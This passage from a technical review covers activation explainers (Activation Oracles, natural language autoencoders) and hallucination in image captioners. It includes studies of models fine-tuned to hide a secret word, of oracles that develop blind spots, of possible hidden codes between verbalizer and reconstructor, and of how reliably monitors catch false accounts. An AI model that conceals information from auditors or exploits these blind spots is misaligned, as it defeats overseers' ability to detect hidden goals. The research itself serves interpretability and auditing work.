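Bauer and colleagues argue that the LatentQA data, which earlier Activation Oracles learned from, has the same fault. Its questions are about specific details of a complicated prompt, which the activations often may not contain in a form the oracle can retrieve. Training on such questions could teach an oracle to guess or to be vague. Pan and colleagues may have made this more likely by sometimes leaving out the activations over the instruction, so that fewer activations could contain the answer.

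Bauer and colleagues built a replacement from the target model's own chains of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a chain of thought and splits it into a beginning and a continuation.
2. It writes a question about the continuation. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the beginning but plausibly answerable from the activations there.
3. The oracle receives activations from the beginning and learns to give the answer.

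Suppose a model adding up a bill has just counted one item twice. In the continuation, it identifies the mistake and starts again. "What is the model about to do?" would be a suitable question, provided the activations already contain some sign of the mistake.

Bauer and colleagues also changed the task of predicting nearby text. The original recipe used web pages, where an oracle can often predict the next words just by knowing the previous ones. They replaced these with text that the target model had generated itself. The table shows the effect on AObench, where 0 is chance level:

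| Training recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 |
| Original, with the target model's own text for prediction | 0.274 |
| Original, with the new questions | 0.310 |
| All changes, including more layers and stronger injection | 0.435 |

The new questions brought the largest single improvement, but they differ from LatentQA in several ways. They are about the target model's reasoning instead of its prompt, and a newer model wrote them. Much of AObench is also about reasoning, so some of the gain may come from training on material closer to the test.

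The "answerable" label is also only Sonnet's judgment, and Sonnet sees the text but not the activations. The target model chooses its words partly at random, so it might have continued the same beginning differently. If it would have noticed the mistake in only half of its continuations, the earlier activations could not reliably predict the recorded answer. Researchers could check for this by generating several continuations and keeping only the questions whose answers stay the same.

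The warm start for NLAs has a similar weakness, because the summaries come from a model that reads only the text. Bazzani and Mossing used Sonnet 4.6 to write them. It is much more capable than Qwen3-8B, their target model, and may list features that Qwen's activation does not represent. The verbalizer can reproduce those features only by guessing, much as LLaVA has to guess at objects its encoder doesn't capture.

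### More layers and more positions

Giving the explainer more input can also close the gap between the input and the target. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles for Qwen3-8B worked best with activations from layer 22 of 36. Moving from layer 18 to layer 22 raised the AObench score by 0.025, and giving the oracle layers 21 to 25 together raised it by 0.05. The biggest improvements were on tasks about how a fine-tuned model differs from the original.

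Giving the oracle activations from more token positions also helped, and hallucination fell roughly in proportion to the number of activations. In one test, the oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20, it did as well as Qwen3-8B did by reading the text and answering the same question. But extra positions also make text inversion easier, so some of this improvement may not come from a better reading of the model's reasoning.

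Bazzani and Mossing found that giving an NLA extra layers helped with particular kinds of information. Six of the secret words are easier to read from an early layer, and their NLA with 28 layers of input named these more often than the ordinary NLA did. It was also better at naming concepts that the researchers had added to the activations at layer 12, which is less surprising because the ordinary NLA received nothing from before layer 24.

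The vector that pools earlier positions helped less. It is an average of transformed activations, weighted by how well each earlier activation matches the current one. Compared with the 28-layer version, it clearly improved results on only one test, identifying which of three periods a book passage came from. Clues to the period are probably spread over many words, while a secret word can be readable at a single position.

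Bazzani and Mossing also tried giving the verbalizer 12 neighboring activations directly. The resulting explanations contained an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens copied from the source text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. Copying works well for the reconstructor, but a reader learns little about the target model from a quotation of its input. A reconstructor they trained on only the last 12 tokens of the source text, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for this NLA.

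None of these changes improved performance on two tests. In one, the oracle had to infer a blogger's age group. In the other, it had to tell whether a misleading hint had caused the target model's wrong answer, which depends on what the model would have done without the hint. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about either. If so, training an oracle on such questions would only teach it to guess.

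### Oracles that learn not to say a word

The opposite mismatch can happen when an activation contains something that the training answers never mention. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Tobias Bersia and Tatiana Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") without saying it. They then trained an oracle on activations from each copy, using the same questions and answers every time.

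Training an oracle on the "leaf" model made it worse at reading that model. In the main comparison, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same word named it 35% of the time.

The cross-entropy loss is a plausible reason, though the experiments don't test this directly. If every activation from the "leaf" model pushes the oracle slightly toward outputting "leaf", and the right answer is almost never "leaf", the oracle can lower its loss by learning to suppress the word.

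Bersia and Gaintseva found that a simple classifier could still use an oracle's internal vectors near its last layers to identify which of the five words the target model was hiding. For activations taken while the target models gave hints, the classifier was right 93.0% of the time with the "leaf" oracle and 94.3% with the original one. But when they converted the same kind of vectors into word scores, "leaf" had a median rank of about 8,800 in the "leaf" oracle and 3 in the original when the target was the cooperative "leaf" model.

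The classifier may be recognizing some other trace of each fine-tuned model instead of the word itself. The original oracle's success is stronger evidence that the activations contain the word. Removing the fine-tuning changes from layers 18 to 23 of the oracles also made the right word 1.5 to 3 times as probable, which suggests a problem in how the oracles turn information into answers.

The blind spot also follows the oracle and not the model it reads. Bersia and Gaintseva trained one model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", and measured the probability that each oracle gave to the two words while the model was giving hints:

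| Oracle | "leaf" | "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original model | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| Trained on the "leaf" model | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| Trained on the "moon" model | 0.069 | 0.143 |

In proportion to the original oracle's figures, each of the others lost most on its own word. The "leaf" oracle's probability was 82% lower for "leaf" and 25% lower for "moon", while the "moon" oracle's was 55% lower for "moon" and slightly higher for "leaf". (Bersia and Gaintseva write that the "moon" oracle gave "moon" a lower probability than "leaf". Their figures show the reverse, but the comparison with the original oracle still supports their conclusion.)

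An oracle with a blind spot can still be confident. When the "leaf" oracle read the "leaf" model, it gave its top answer an average probability of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the original oracle, even though it was right less often.

This matters for auditors, who might naturally train an oracle on the very model they want to examine. If the oracle doesn't mention a secret, that is weak evidence that there is none. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is hiding a particular word, and assumes the oracle would never name the word if it weren't there. If the oracle detects the word 94% of the time when it is there, and doesn't name it, the chance falls to about 6%. With a detection rate of 35%, it falls only to 39%.

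The 94% figure is favorable because it comes from models that were giving hints or otherwise cooperating. All the oracles did worse on models that had learned to refuse questions about the word. The experiments cover one base model and five common words, so detection rates for something like a hidden goal could be very different.

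## Why rewarding reconstruction does not remove false claims

The second stage of NLA training has no target text that could include details the activation lacks, and the verbalizer's reward depends only on how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. False claims persist despite this, and captioning researchers found a similar problem in 2018.

### Captioners that scored higher and invented more

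*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach et al.) compares two ways of training the same captioners. The first raises the probability of human-written captions. The second adds reinforcement learning, in which the captioner writes a caption, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring captions more likely. The score, CIDEr, measures how many words and short phrases a caption shares with human captions of the same image, and gives more weight to rare phrases.

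Reinforcement learning raised the TopDown captioner's CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of its captions with an invented object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%. A simpler captioner without attention hallucinated slightly less after the same training.

CIDEr can reward this because it doesn't measure whether a caption is true. If people described a photograph as "a man sitting at a desk with a laptop", a caption that adds "and a mouse" shares nearly all of its phrases with theirs. Adding an invented mouse lowers the score no more than adding a real lamp that nobody mentioned, and a cautious caption such as "a man indoors" scores much lower than a caption with either addition.

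The reward for an NLA is even less of a check on truth, because it compares two vectors and doesn't compare the explanation with any text.

### How a false claim earns a reward

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a text about a historical dynasty, for which an NLA might name a king of that dynasty whom the text never mentions. Suppose the text is about King Sejong of Joseon, and the activation has four components: 3 for Joseon Korea, 2 for royalty, 1 for Sejong and 0 for Jungjong, another Joseon king. (The numbers are invented, and real NLAs also rescale vectors to length 1.)

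| Explanation | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| "Korean history" | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 5 |
| "King Jungjong of Joseon" | (3, 2, 0, 1) | 2 |
| "A king of Joseon" | (3, 2, 0, 0) | 1 |
| "King Sejong of Joseon" | (3, 2, 1, 0) | 0 |

For reconstruction, naming the wrong king is better than not mentioning a king at all, because the name also conveys that the text is about royalty. Writing "a king of Joseon" is better still, but that doesn't necessarily mean training would teach the verbalizer to leave out names it isn't sure of.

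But the reconstructor is learning too. Suppose ten kings are equally likely, and the verbalizer names the right one 30% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other nine. A reconstructor trained to minimize squared error learns to hedge. It sets the named king's component to 0.3 and each of the others to about 0.08. The average error on the king's identity is then

1 − (0.3² + 9 · 0.078²) ≈ 0.86

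If the explanation is "a king of Joseon", the reconstructor does best by setting all ten components to 0.1, which gives an error of 0.90. So the verbalizer gets a higher average reward by naming a king, even though the name is wrong 70% of the time. The reconstructor can treat the name as a weak clue, but a person who reads the explanation will probably take it literally.

A verbalizer could in principle be wrong every time without lowering its reconstruction score. If it always swapped the names of two kings, the reconstructor would learn to swap them back. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves more generally that any consistent relabeling of the explanations leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, provided that the reconstructor undoes it, even though a reader sees different claims. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore cannot guarantee that the explanations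 are true when read as ordinary English.

The proof shows only that such private conventions are possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes lowered FVE only slightly, and the loss didn't grow during training. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but not against a code that swaps one name for another, because translation would preserve the swap.

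A better test for swapped meanings uses a reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tried this on two released NLAs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor was no worse than the verbalizer's own at telling true accounts of a conversation from false ones. For Gemma-3-12B, the verbalizer's own reconstructor did better in some tests, which suggests that this pair had developed some private meanings for words. Most false claims can probably help reconstruction without such private meanings, since a wrong name from the right dynasty is informative even in its ordinary sense.

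### What happens when claims are deleted

If false claims help reconstruction, deleting them should increase the reconstruction error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims about the source text from explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and measured how much the error changed. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both differences were averages over many explanations, and the results for individual claims were too noisy to show reliably whether a given claim was true.

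Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought further training might reduce confabulation, because true claims matter more for reconstruction, but they didn't observe this. The king example suggests why. Replacing "Jungjong" with "Sejong" would raise the verbalizer's reward, but it can make that correction only if it can work out from the activation that Sejong is right. If it can't, deleting the wrong name may still lower the reward.

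Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion test differently. They think the reconstructor responds to how close a claim's wording comes to the right region of activation space, and that true claims about the text tend to be the closest. If the reward measured truth, they argue, false claims would be penalized equally whether or not they were related to the text. The ordering of true, related and unrelated claims fits their account well, but it doesn't rule out a reward that favors truth indirectly, since closeness often correlates with truth.

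In another test, designed to look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote explanations to be coherent, which meant removing claims that contradicted each other, and FVE dropped substantially. When two claims conflict, at least one is false, so some of the lost information may have come from false claims, though the rewriting may also have removed true ones. The three invented names for Di'Jonn Grizzell are all wrong, but because they end in similar letters, they may together have given the reconstructor a better idea of the real name.

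### Do false claims become more common during training?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning leaves the rate of false claims unchanged or makes it worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the rate stayed roughly flat while FVE rose. They think this suggests reinforcement learning probably doesn't directly encourage confabulation.

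In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek and colleagues reran the same recipe on three open models and found that confabulation rose with FVE. The correlations were 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B. These figures sound decisive, but they don't concern false claims alone. They use an index that averages assertion risk R (the share of false or unsupported claims) with the number of writing defects per explanation D, each relative to its value at the start of reinforcement learning:

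I(t) = ½ · [R(t) / R(0) + D(t) / D(0)]

Most of the rise in this index seems to come from defects in the writing. Late in training, the explanations had 0.71 to 1.00 more defects than at the start, and the final NLAs had 1.38 to 1.63 in total, so defects had increased by roughly three-quarters or more. Assertion risk rose by at most 11 percentage points, or about a sixth of its starting value. The correlations are also a poor guide to the size of the change, because two quantities that both climb steadily during training will be highly correlated even if one rises very little.

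The two groups therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined steadily. In informal experiments, removing a logarithm from the reward produced much better writing at the same FVE, but slowed training.

The remaining disagreement is over whether false claims rise moderately, and a third experiment supports a rise. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) and had Claude Opus 4.8 score each claim from 0 for false to 1 for true. The average fell from 21% at the start of reinforcement learning to 7.6% at the end. Part of this drop may again reflect worse writing, because the judge was told to score nonsensical claims as 0.

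For small open models, the evidence favors a rise. It may not happen in the Claude models, which are more capable and whose explanations can be about three times as long. Zhang and Turner note that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims were true 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details, all well above their own NLA's average. But its FVE was lower, at 0.61 compared with 0.70. (FVE isn't strictly comparable between target models, since some activations are harder to rebuild than others.) Nobody has yet applied the same judge to Claude and the open models throughout training, which would be the obvious way to find out.

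Whichever side is right, most of the false claims predated reinforcement learning. If assertion risk rose by no more than 11 points, it was already at least about two-thirds after the warm start. In Zhang and Turner's experiment, the average truth score at that stage was 21%. Reinforcement learning seems to do little to correct the guessing that the warm start encourages.

### An NLA that started from falsehoods

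Zhang and Turner also changed the summaries to test how much the warm start matters. In the first version, they added a sentence to every summary calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but within 100 steps of reinforcement learning the sentence disappeared from all the explanations. In the second version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries through metaphors, such as ones about merchant networks. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of explanations mentioned Carthage.

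For the third version, they asked Claude to write statements that were related to the text but entirely false. For example, a notice about a Latin American textile workshop led to a claim that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. The table compares the resulting NLA with one that had a normal start. Truth is the average score that Claude Opus 4.8 gave.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
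|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Truth after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Truth after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA trained on falsehoods was almost as good at reconstruction, although its claims were about a tenth as likely to be true.

The reward explains fairly well why the repeated sentence about Carthage disappeared but the false claims remained. A sentence that is the same in every explanation gives the reconstructor no information about a particular activation, and it uses up part of a 150-token limit. A false claim about Portuguese fishing villages appears only for certain texts, so it carries some information about them.

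The penalty for drifting from the starting model could also have preserved the false claims, since in this case the starting model already confabulated. But the same penalty should have protected Carthage, and it did so only briefly.

Zhang and Turner suggest another reason for the high FVE. Even when Claude was told to make everything false, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last token contributes most to reconstruction. In a side experiment, they kept only this final paragraph of the normal summaries and still reached an FVE of 0.67. Similarly, Bazzani and Mossing's reconstructor reached 0.64 from only the last 12 tokens of the source text. A few accurate words at the end may be enough for a good score, which leaves little pressure for the rest of the explanation to be accurate.

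These experiments used one small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration. A larger model might recover better from false summaries. But the experiments show that explanations can have a high FVE even when they are almost entirely false.

### Information that a single best guess misses

Rewarding reconstruction can also discourage true and useful statements. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several tests over 500 steps of reinforcement learning. All of them improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the explanations got worse at mentioning a plausible method for a math problem and at revealing the period of a book, even though the reconstruction reward was still improving. Recovery of secret words and of concepts the researchers had injected kept improving for most of training. They suggest that training may replace information that does little to help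 rebuild the activation with information that helps more.

Lek and colleagues identify a kind of information that earns no reward. Suppose an activation is an arrow of length 1 that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but it doesn't help the reconstructor, which has to output a single arrow of length 1.

| Explanation | Possible directions | Average arrow | Lowest expected squared error |
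|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right, left, up, down | Zero | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Right, left | Zero | 2 |
| "Right" | Right | Right | 0 |

If the reconstructor is given "horizontal" and outputs the vector pointing right, its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. If it is given nothing and outputs the same vector, the possible errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. In general, the lowest expected error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Anything added to the explanation that leaves μ unchanged earns no extra reward.

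Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation:

x = a · h + b · ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here h is the activation and ε is random noise, and the reconstructor has to separate them. Suppose the true direction is "right", at (1, 0), and the noisy copy (after rescaling) is at (0.55, 0.5). The copy is 0.67 away from "right" and 0.74 from "up", so the reconstructor can barely tell which is correct from the copy alone. If the explanation includes the word "horizontal", the reconstructor can rule out "up", and the remaining alternative, "left", is 1.63 away. The explanation is rewarded because it makes the activation easier to recover.

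Very little noise would give the answer away, and pure noise would bring back the original problem. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a range of noise levels:

R = −½ ∫ E ‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ, with λ = log(a² / b²) from −8 to 8

ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. With an ideal reconstructor, "horizontal" raises this reward by about log 2 on average, or one bit, which is exactly the information needed to cut four equally likely options to two.

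Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on the same three models. Each cell lists the ordinary NLA's result first and Flow-NLA's second.

| Target model | Assertion risk | Confabulated token coverage | Writing defects | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 68.3% → 54.7% | 1.63 → 0.99 | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 44.2% → 33.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 | 84.2% → 83.8% |
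| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 41.5% → 38.9% | 1.50 → 0.75 | 77.5% → 78.4% |

Assertion risk was 9 to 17 points lower with Flow-NLA, and the explanations remained about as useful for classification. But between 61% and 73% of the assessed claims were still false or unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly stopped reinforcement learning from raising assertion risk, which stayed near or below its level after the warm start.

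A captioner can lower its hallucination rate by becoming vague, and Flow-NLA could have done the same. The hard-negative test helps check this because it measures whether an explanation distinguishes its text from a very similar one. Flow-NLA did as well as the ordinary NLA on Apertus and slightly worse on Qwen and Gemma, by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where the NLAs score 1.2 to 2.4. Greater vagueness might therefore explain a little of the improvement, but probably not most of it.

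It is less clear why Flow-NLA makes fewer false claims. The arrows example shows that the ordinary reward can ignore true information, but not that it encourages falsehoods or that the new reward discourages them. A king's name that is right 30% of the time would still help a reconstructor that has a noisy copy of the activation. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA may still reward unsupported wording. Flow-NLA differs from the ordinary NLA in other ways, such as scoring explanations with a running average of recent reconstructors, so the new objective may not be the only reason for the drop in false claims.

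### Identifying a state without explaining it

Better reconstruction may not remove false claims, even in principle. To illustrate the gap between identifying an activation and explaining it, Šekrst and Geld use an explanation with two claims. The first is that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the vector. If the second claim were instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the reward would change only as far as the new words moved the rebuilt vector.

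In an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model seemed to represent Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If Texas had played no part in the computation, the swap should not have changed the answer. Reconstruction includes no comparable test of whether an explanation is right about an internal state's role.

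Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already published evidence that some NLA explanations describe more than the text, including the edit that changed the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". Signs of evaluation awareness in the explanations also rose and fell as predicted. Šekrst and Geld accept these results but point out that the support comes from the experiments, not the reconstruction score. They also think the results allow other interpretations. For instance, a state that responds to artificial-looking prompts could behave much like a belief that a test is under way.

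The distinction between identifying a state and explaining it is useful, but the two can overlap. "The model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'" describes what a state does, and it may also be the best way to identify that state. Then the reconstruction reward favors the right explanation, at least over explanations that would lead to a different vector. The argument that this reward does not remove false claims is strongest when several accounts of a state's role would all lead to nearly the same vector.

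*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested a related difference on about 95 conversations for each of two target models. In the easier task, a monitor had to find the conversation that a short account described. In the harder one, it had to pick the true account from alternatives with one or two false claims. Scores are scaled so that 0% matches a baseline with shuffled evidence, meaning the evidence didn't help, and 100% is a perfect ranking.

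For Qwen2.5-7B, monitors that used the explanation, or the activation itself through the NLA's reconstructor, scored 58% to 74% on the easier task. On the harder task, a language model given the explanations scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. The same language model scored 92% to 100% when given the conversations themselves, so the task was not too difficult. NLA training does not require an explanation to rule out a similar but false account, and most of these explanations did not rule one out.

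Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise treating NLA explanations as hypotheses and confirming them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld object that this works best where auditors need it least. Anyone can check a misquotation against the original document, but if an explanation attributes a hidden goal to a production model, there may be no independent record of the model's goals to check it against.

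## Subtracting the prior and strengthening the input

If a captioner relies too heavily on its language prior, a developer can try to correct this while the model generates text, without retraining it. One method is to subtract an estimate of the prior from the model's word scores, and another is to make the model respond more strongly to the image. Captioning researchers have tried both, but the evidence for subtraction is weaker than its popularity suggests.

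### Visual contrastive decoding step by step

Leng, Zhang and colleagues, in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, introduced the best-known version, usually called VCD. It repeats these steps for every word:

1. The model scores each possible next word given the real image, the prompt and the caption so far.
2. It scores the words again with a copy of the image covered in random noise.
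3. A formula combines the two sets of scores (logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities).
4. A cutoff removes every word that is much less likely than the top word given the real image.
5. The model chooses the next word from those that remain.

The formula is

score(y) = (1 + a) · logit(y | image) − a · logit(y | damaged image)

Leng and colleagues set a to 1, and the cutoff removes words with less than a tenth of the top word's probability. In one of their examples, the picture shows a black banana. With the real image, "black" scores 5.45 points higher than "yellow". With the noisy image, "yellow" scores 2.17 points higher than "black". The formula gives "black" a lead of 2 · 5.45 + 2.17, or about 13 points. (The model already preferred the right answer here, so the subtraction only widened the lead.)

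The method leaves the prior in place. If the noisy image gives the model no information, setting a to 1 counts the prior once and the evidence from the original image twice. In the earlier kitchen example, the image's factor of 4 for "toaster" becomes 16. Since the prior odds are 8 to 1 for "fridge", "toaster" is now twice as likely as "fridge". But if the model had already given the image its proper weight, counting it twice would introduce errors.

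The same calculation works for an activation explainer. Suppose the explainer is about to name a Korean king and scores the next word once with the activation and once without it. These illustrative numbers are log probabilities, which rank words in the same order as logits.

| Next word | Probability with the activation | Probability without it | Score with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sejong | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.88 |
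| Jungjong | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| A stray word | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 |

"Sejong" is the most likely word with or without the activation, perhaps because Sejong is the more famous king. But "Jungjong" is six times as likely with the activation as without it, and it ranks first after the subtraction.

The stray word shows why the method needs a cutoff. It is very unlikely even with the activation, but a hundred times less likely without the activation, so it scores higher than "Sejong". An explainer that sampled from these three words by their new scores would choose the stray word 31% of the time. The cutoff here is a tenth of 0.5, or 0.05, which removes the stray word and keeps both kings' names.

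The subtraction corrects a mistake if the text is about Jungjong but creates one if the text is about Sejong. It also can't supply information missing from the activation. If the activation doesn't indicate which king the text is about, the kings' probabilities should be about the same with and without it, so the subtraction leaves their order unchanged.

### Damaged, missing and different images

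A noisy image is a poor substitute for the prior if the model can still recognize some of what it shows, because the subtraction then penalizes objects that are really there. Ren and colleagues avoid this in NoLan by removing the image altogether. In one version a is always 1. In the other, it depends on how much the image changes the model's word probabilities:

a = 0.8 · (tanh(1/γ) + 1)

Here γ is the KL divergence between the probabilities with and without the image, averaged over both directions. The weight approaches 1.6 when the image makes little difference and 0.8 when it makes a large difference. In practice, the weight may vary much less. The average divergences that Ren and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5 correspond to weights of about 1.59 for answers with hallucinations and 1.45 for answers without them. This may be why the adaptive version rarely improved accuracy by more than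 a point over the fixed version.

Favero and colleagues also remove the image, but their method, M3ID, strengthens the correction as the caption gets longer to offset the image's fading influence. The correction's weight at token t is e^(λt) − 1. With λ at 0.02, it is 0 at the start, 1.7 after 50 tokens and 6.4 after 100. The method skips the correction when the most likely word has a probability above 0.3, which protects words that are obvious from the grammar.

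With the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, M3ID lowered CHAIRi from 8.1% to 5.9% and CHAIRs from 17.5% to 13.8%, while coverage rose slightly, from 53.3% to 55.1%. A stronger correction, with λ at 0.1, did worse, with coverage falling to 45.5% and CHAIRi at 7.2%. Penalizing what the prior predicts also penalizes true statements that are predictable. Favero and colleagues describe a picture of a man with a dog on a leash, where the method might leave out the man because the leash already makes a person likely.

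Zhao and colleagues replace the image with a different photograph. They skip the subtraction for words that are almost equally probable with either image, since these are mostly words that keep the sentence fluent. A randomly chosen photograph works about as well as the least similar one in the collection. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5 with a limit of 512 tokens. Recall here means the same as coverage.

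| Decoding | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 54.6% | 16.4% | 72.6% | 106.8 |
| Subtract a noisy image (VCD) | 59.8% | 17.8% | 75.6% | 104.0 |
| Subtract a different image | 43.8% | 11.7% | 75.0% | 103.3 |

Subtracting a different image reduced hallucination without making captions much shorter or less complete, while VCD increased hallucination. Zhao and colleagues attribute the increase to real content that survives in VCD's damaged image. But penalizing real objects would be expected to lower recall, which instead rose by three points. Their own method helped much less on the newer Qwen2.5-VL, lowering CHAIRs from 41.2% to 39.4%.

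### Gains that greedy decoding also delivers

Much of the evidence for these methods compares them with sampling, which draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) argues that VCD and two similar methods improve POPE scores partly because the cutoff makes sampling behave like greedy decoding.

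In one example, LLaVA-1.5 is asked whether a picture contains a cell phone. It gives "no", the right answer, a probability of 91.2%, and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling produces the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The cutoff removes any answer less than a tenth as likely as the top one, which here means below 9.1%. That eliminates "yes", so the model always gets this question right, even without the noisy image.

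Yin and colleagues tested the cutoff alone, without the subtraction, on questions about images from the GQA collection. It raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 1.2 points on the adversarial questions, compared with 1.3 for full VCD, and by 1.6 points on the random questions, compared with 2.8. The cutoff therefore explains much of VCD's gain, but not always all of it.

NoLan's formula has no cutoff, but greedy decoding may explain its results too. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the COCO part of POPE. The greedy results come from Yin and colleagues, and the others from Ren and colleagues.

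| Decoding | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.3% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| Sampling with VCD | 87.7% | 85.4% | 80.9% |
| Sampling with adaptive NoLan | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.8% |
| Greedy, nothing subtracted | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |

NoLan does almost exactly as well as plain greedy decoding. The results come from different papers, so the close match could be partly luck, but some similarity is expected. If the model has no preference between "yes" and "no" without the image, setting a to 1 just doubles the scores, which makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding. In the cell phone example, this would cut the chance of sampling "yes" from 8.8% to about 0.9%.

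Ren and colleagues also report that NoLan is 86.7% accurate over all the COCO questions, compared with 70.3% for M3ID. But the M3ID figures are the same ones that Favero and colleagues published for an older version of LLaVA, so this comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

### A push toward "yes"

Yin and colleagues' other explanation is that VCD shifts the balance of answers toward "yes". With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 39% of the random COCO questions, where the right share is 50%. With noisy images, it answered "yes" to only 28%. Subtracting the noisy-image scores therefore raised the share of "yes" answers to 46%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial GQA questions, the model already answered "yes" 54% of the time. VCD raised this to 63%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

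Yin and colleagues changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close, to show that a push toward "yes" is enough to raise accuracy. Accuracy on the random COCO questions rose to 89.6%, higher than with VCD, although this change can't improve a model's visual perception.

Not every gain fits this account. M3ID lowered an older LLaVA's share of "yes" answers from 84% to 73%, and accuracy rose from 64.9% to 70.3%. That could still be a correction of the balance in the other direction. Leng and colleagues found that VCD raised InstructBLIP's precision on the random COCO questions from 81.7% to 88.6% and left recall almost unchanged. These figures imply that the share of "yes" answers fell from about 48% to 45%, so better balance can't explain the gain, though the cutoff might.

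Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, measured how far VCD moved each of LLaVA-1.5's "yes" answers to POPE questions. VCD pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further toward "yes", by almost as much on average as the right ones (3.3 compared with 3.6 in log odds). A useful correction would push wrong answers toward "no" and leave right ones alone.

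They also replaced the subtraction with a single number added to the "yes" score for every question. The best number gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods they tested. They appear to have chosen it on the same questions, which gave it an advantage. But a constant contains no information about any picture, so if it does this well, a POPE gain of a point or two is very weak evidence that a method makes a model use the picture more effectively.

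### Contrastive decoding in captions

Captions contain no yes-or-no balance to correct, and here the case against VCD is simpler. Bendre and colleagues report these CHAIRs scores for three models:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the cutoff only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
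| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

VCD includes the same cutoff as the third row, so subtracting the noisy image's scores made the captions worse on all three models. When random numbers of a similar size replaced the subtraction, LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.4%, again better than with VCD. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern using greedy decoding throughout, with VCD raising CHAIRs from 21.6% to 25.4%.

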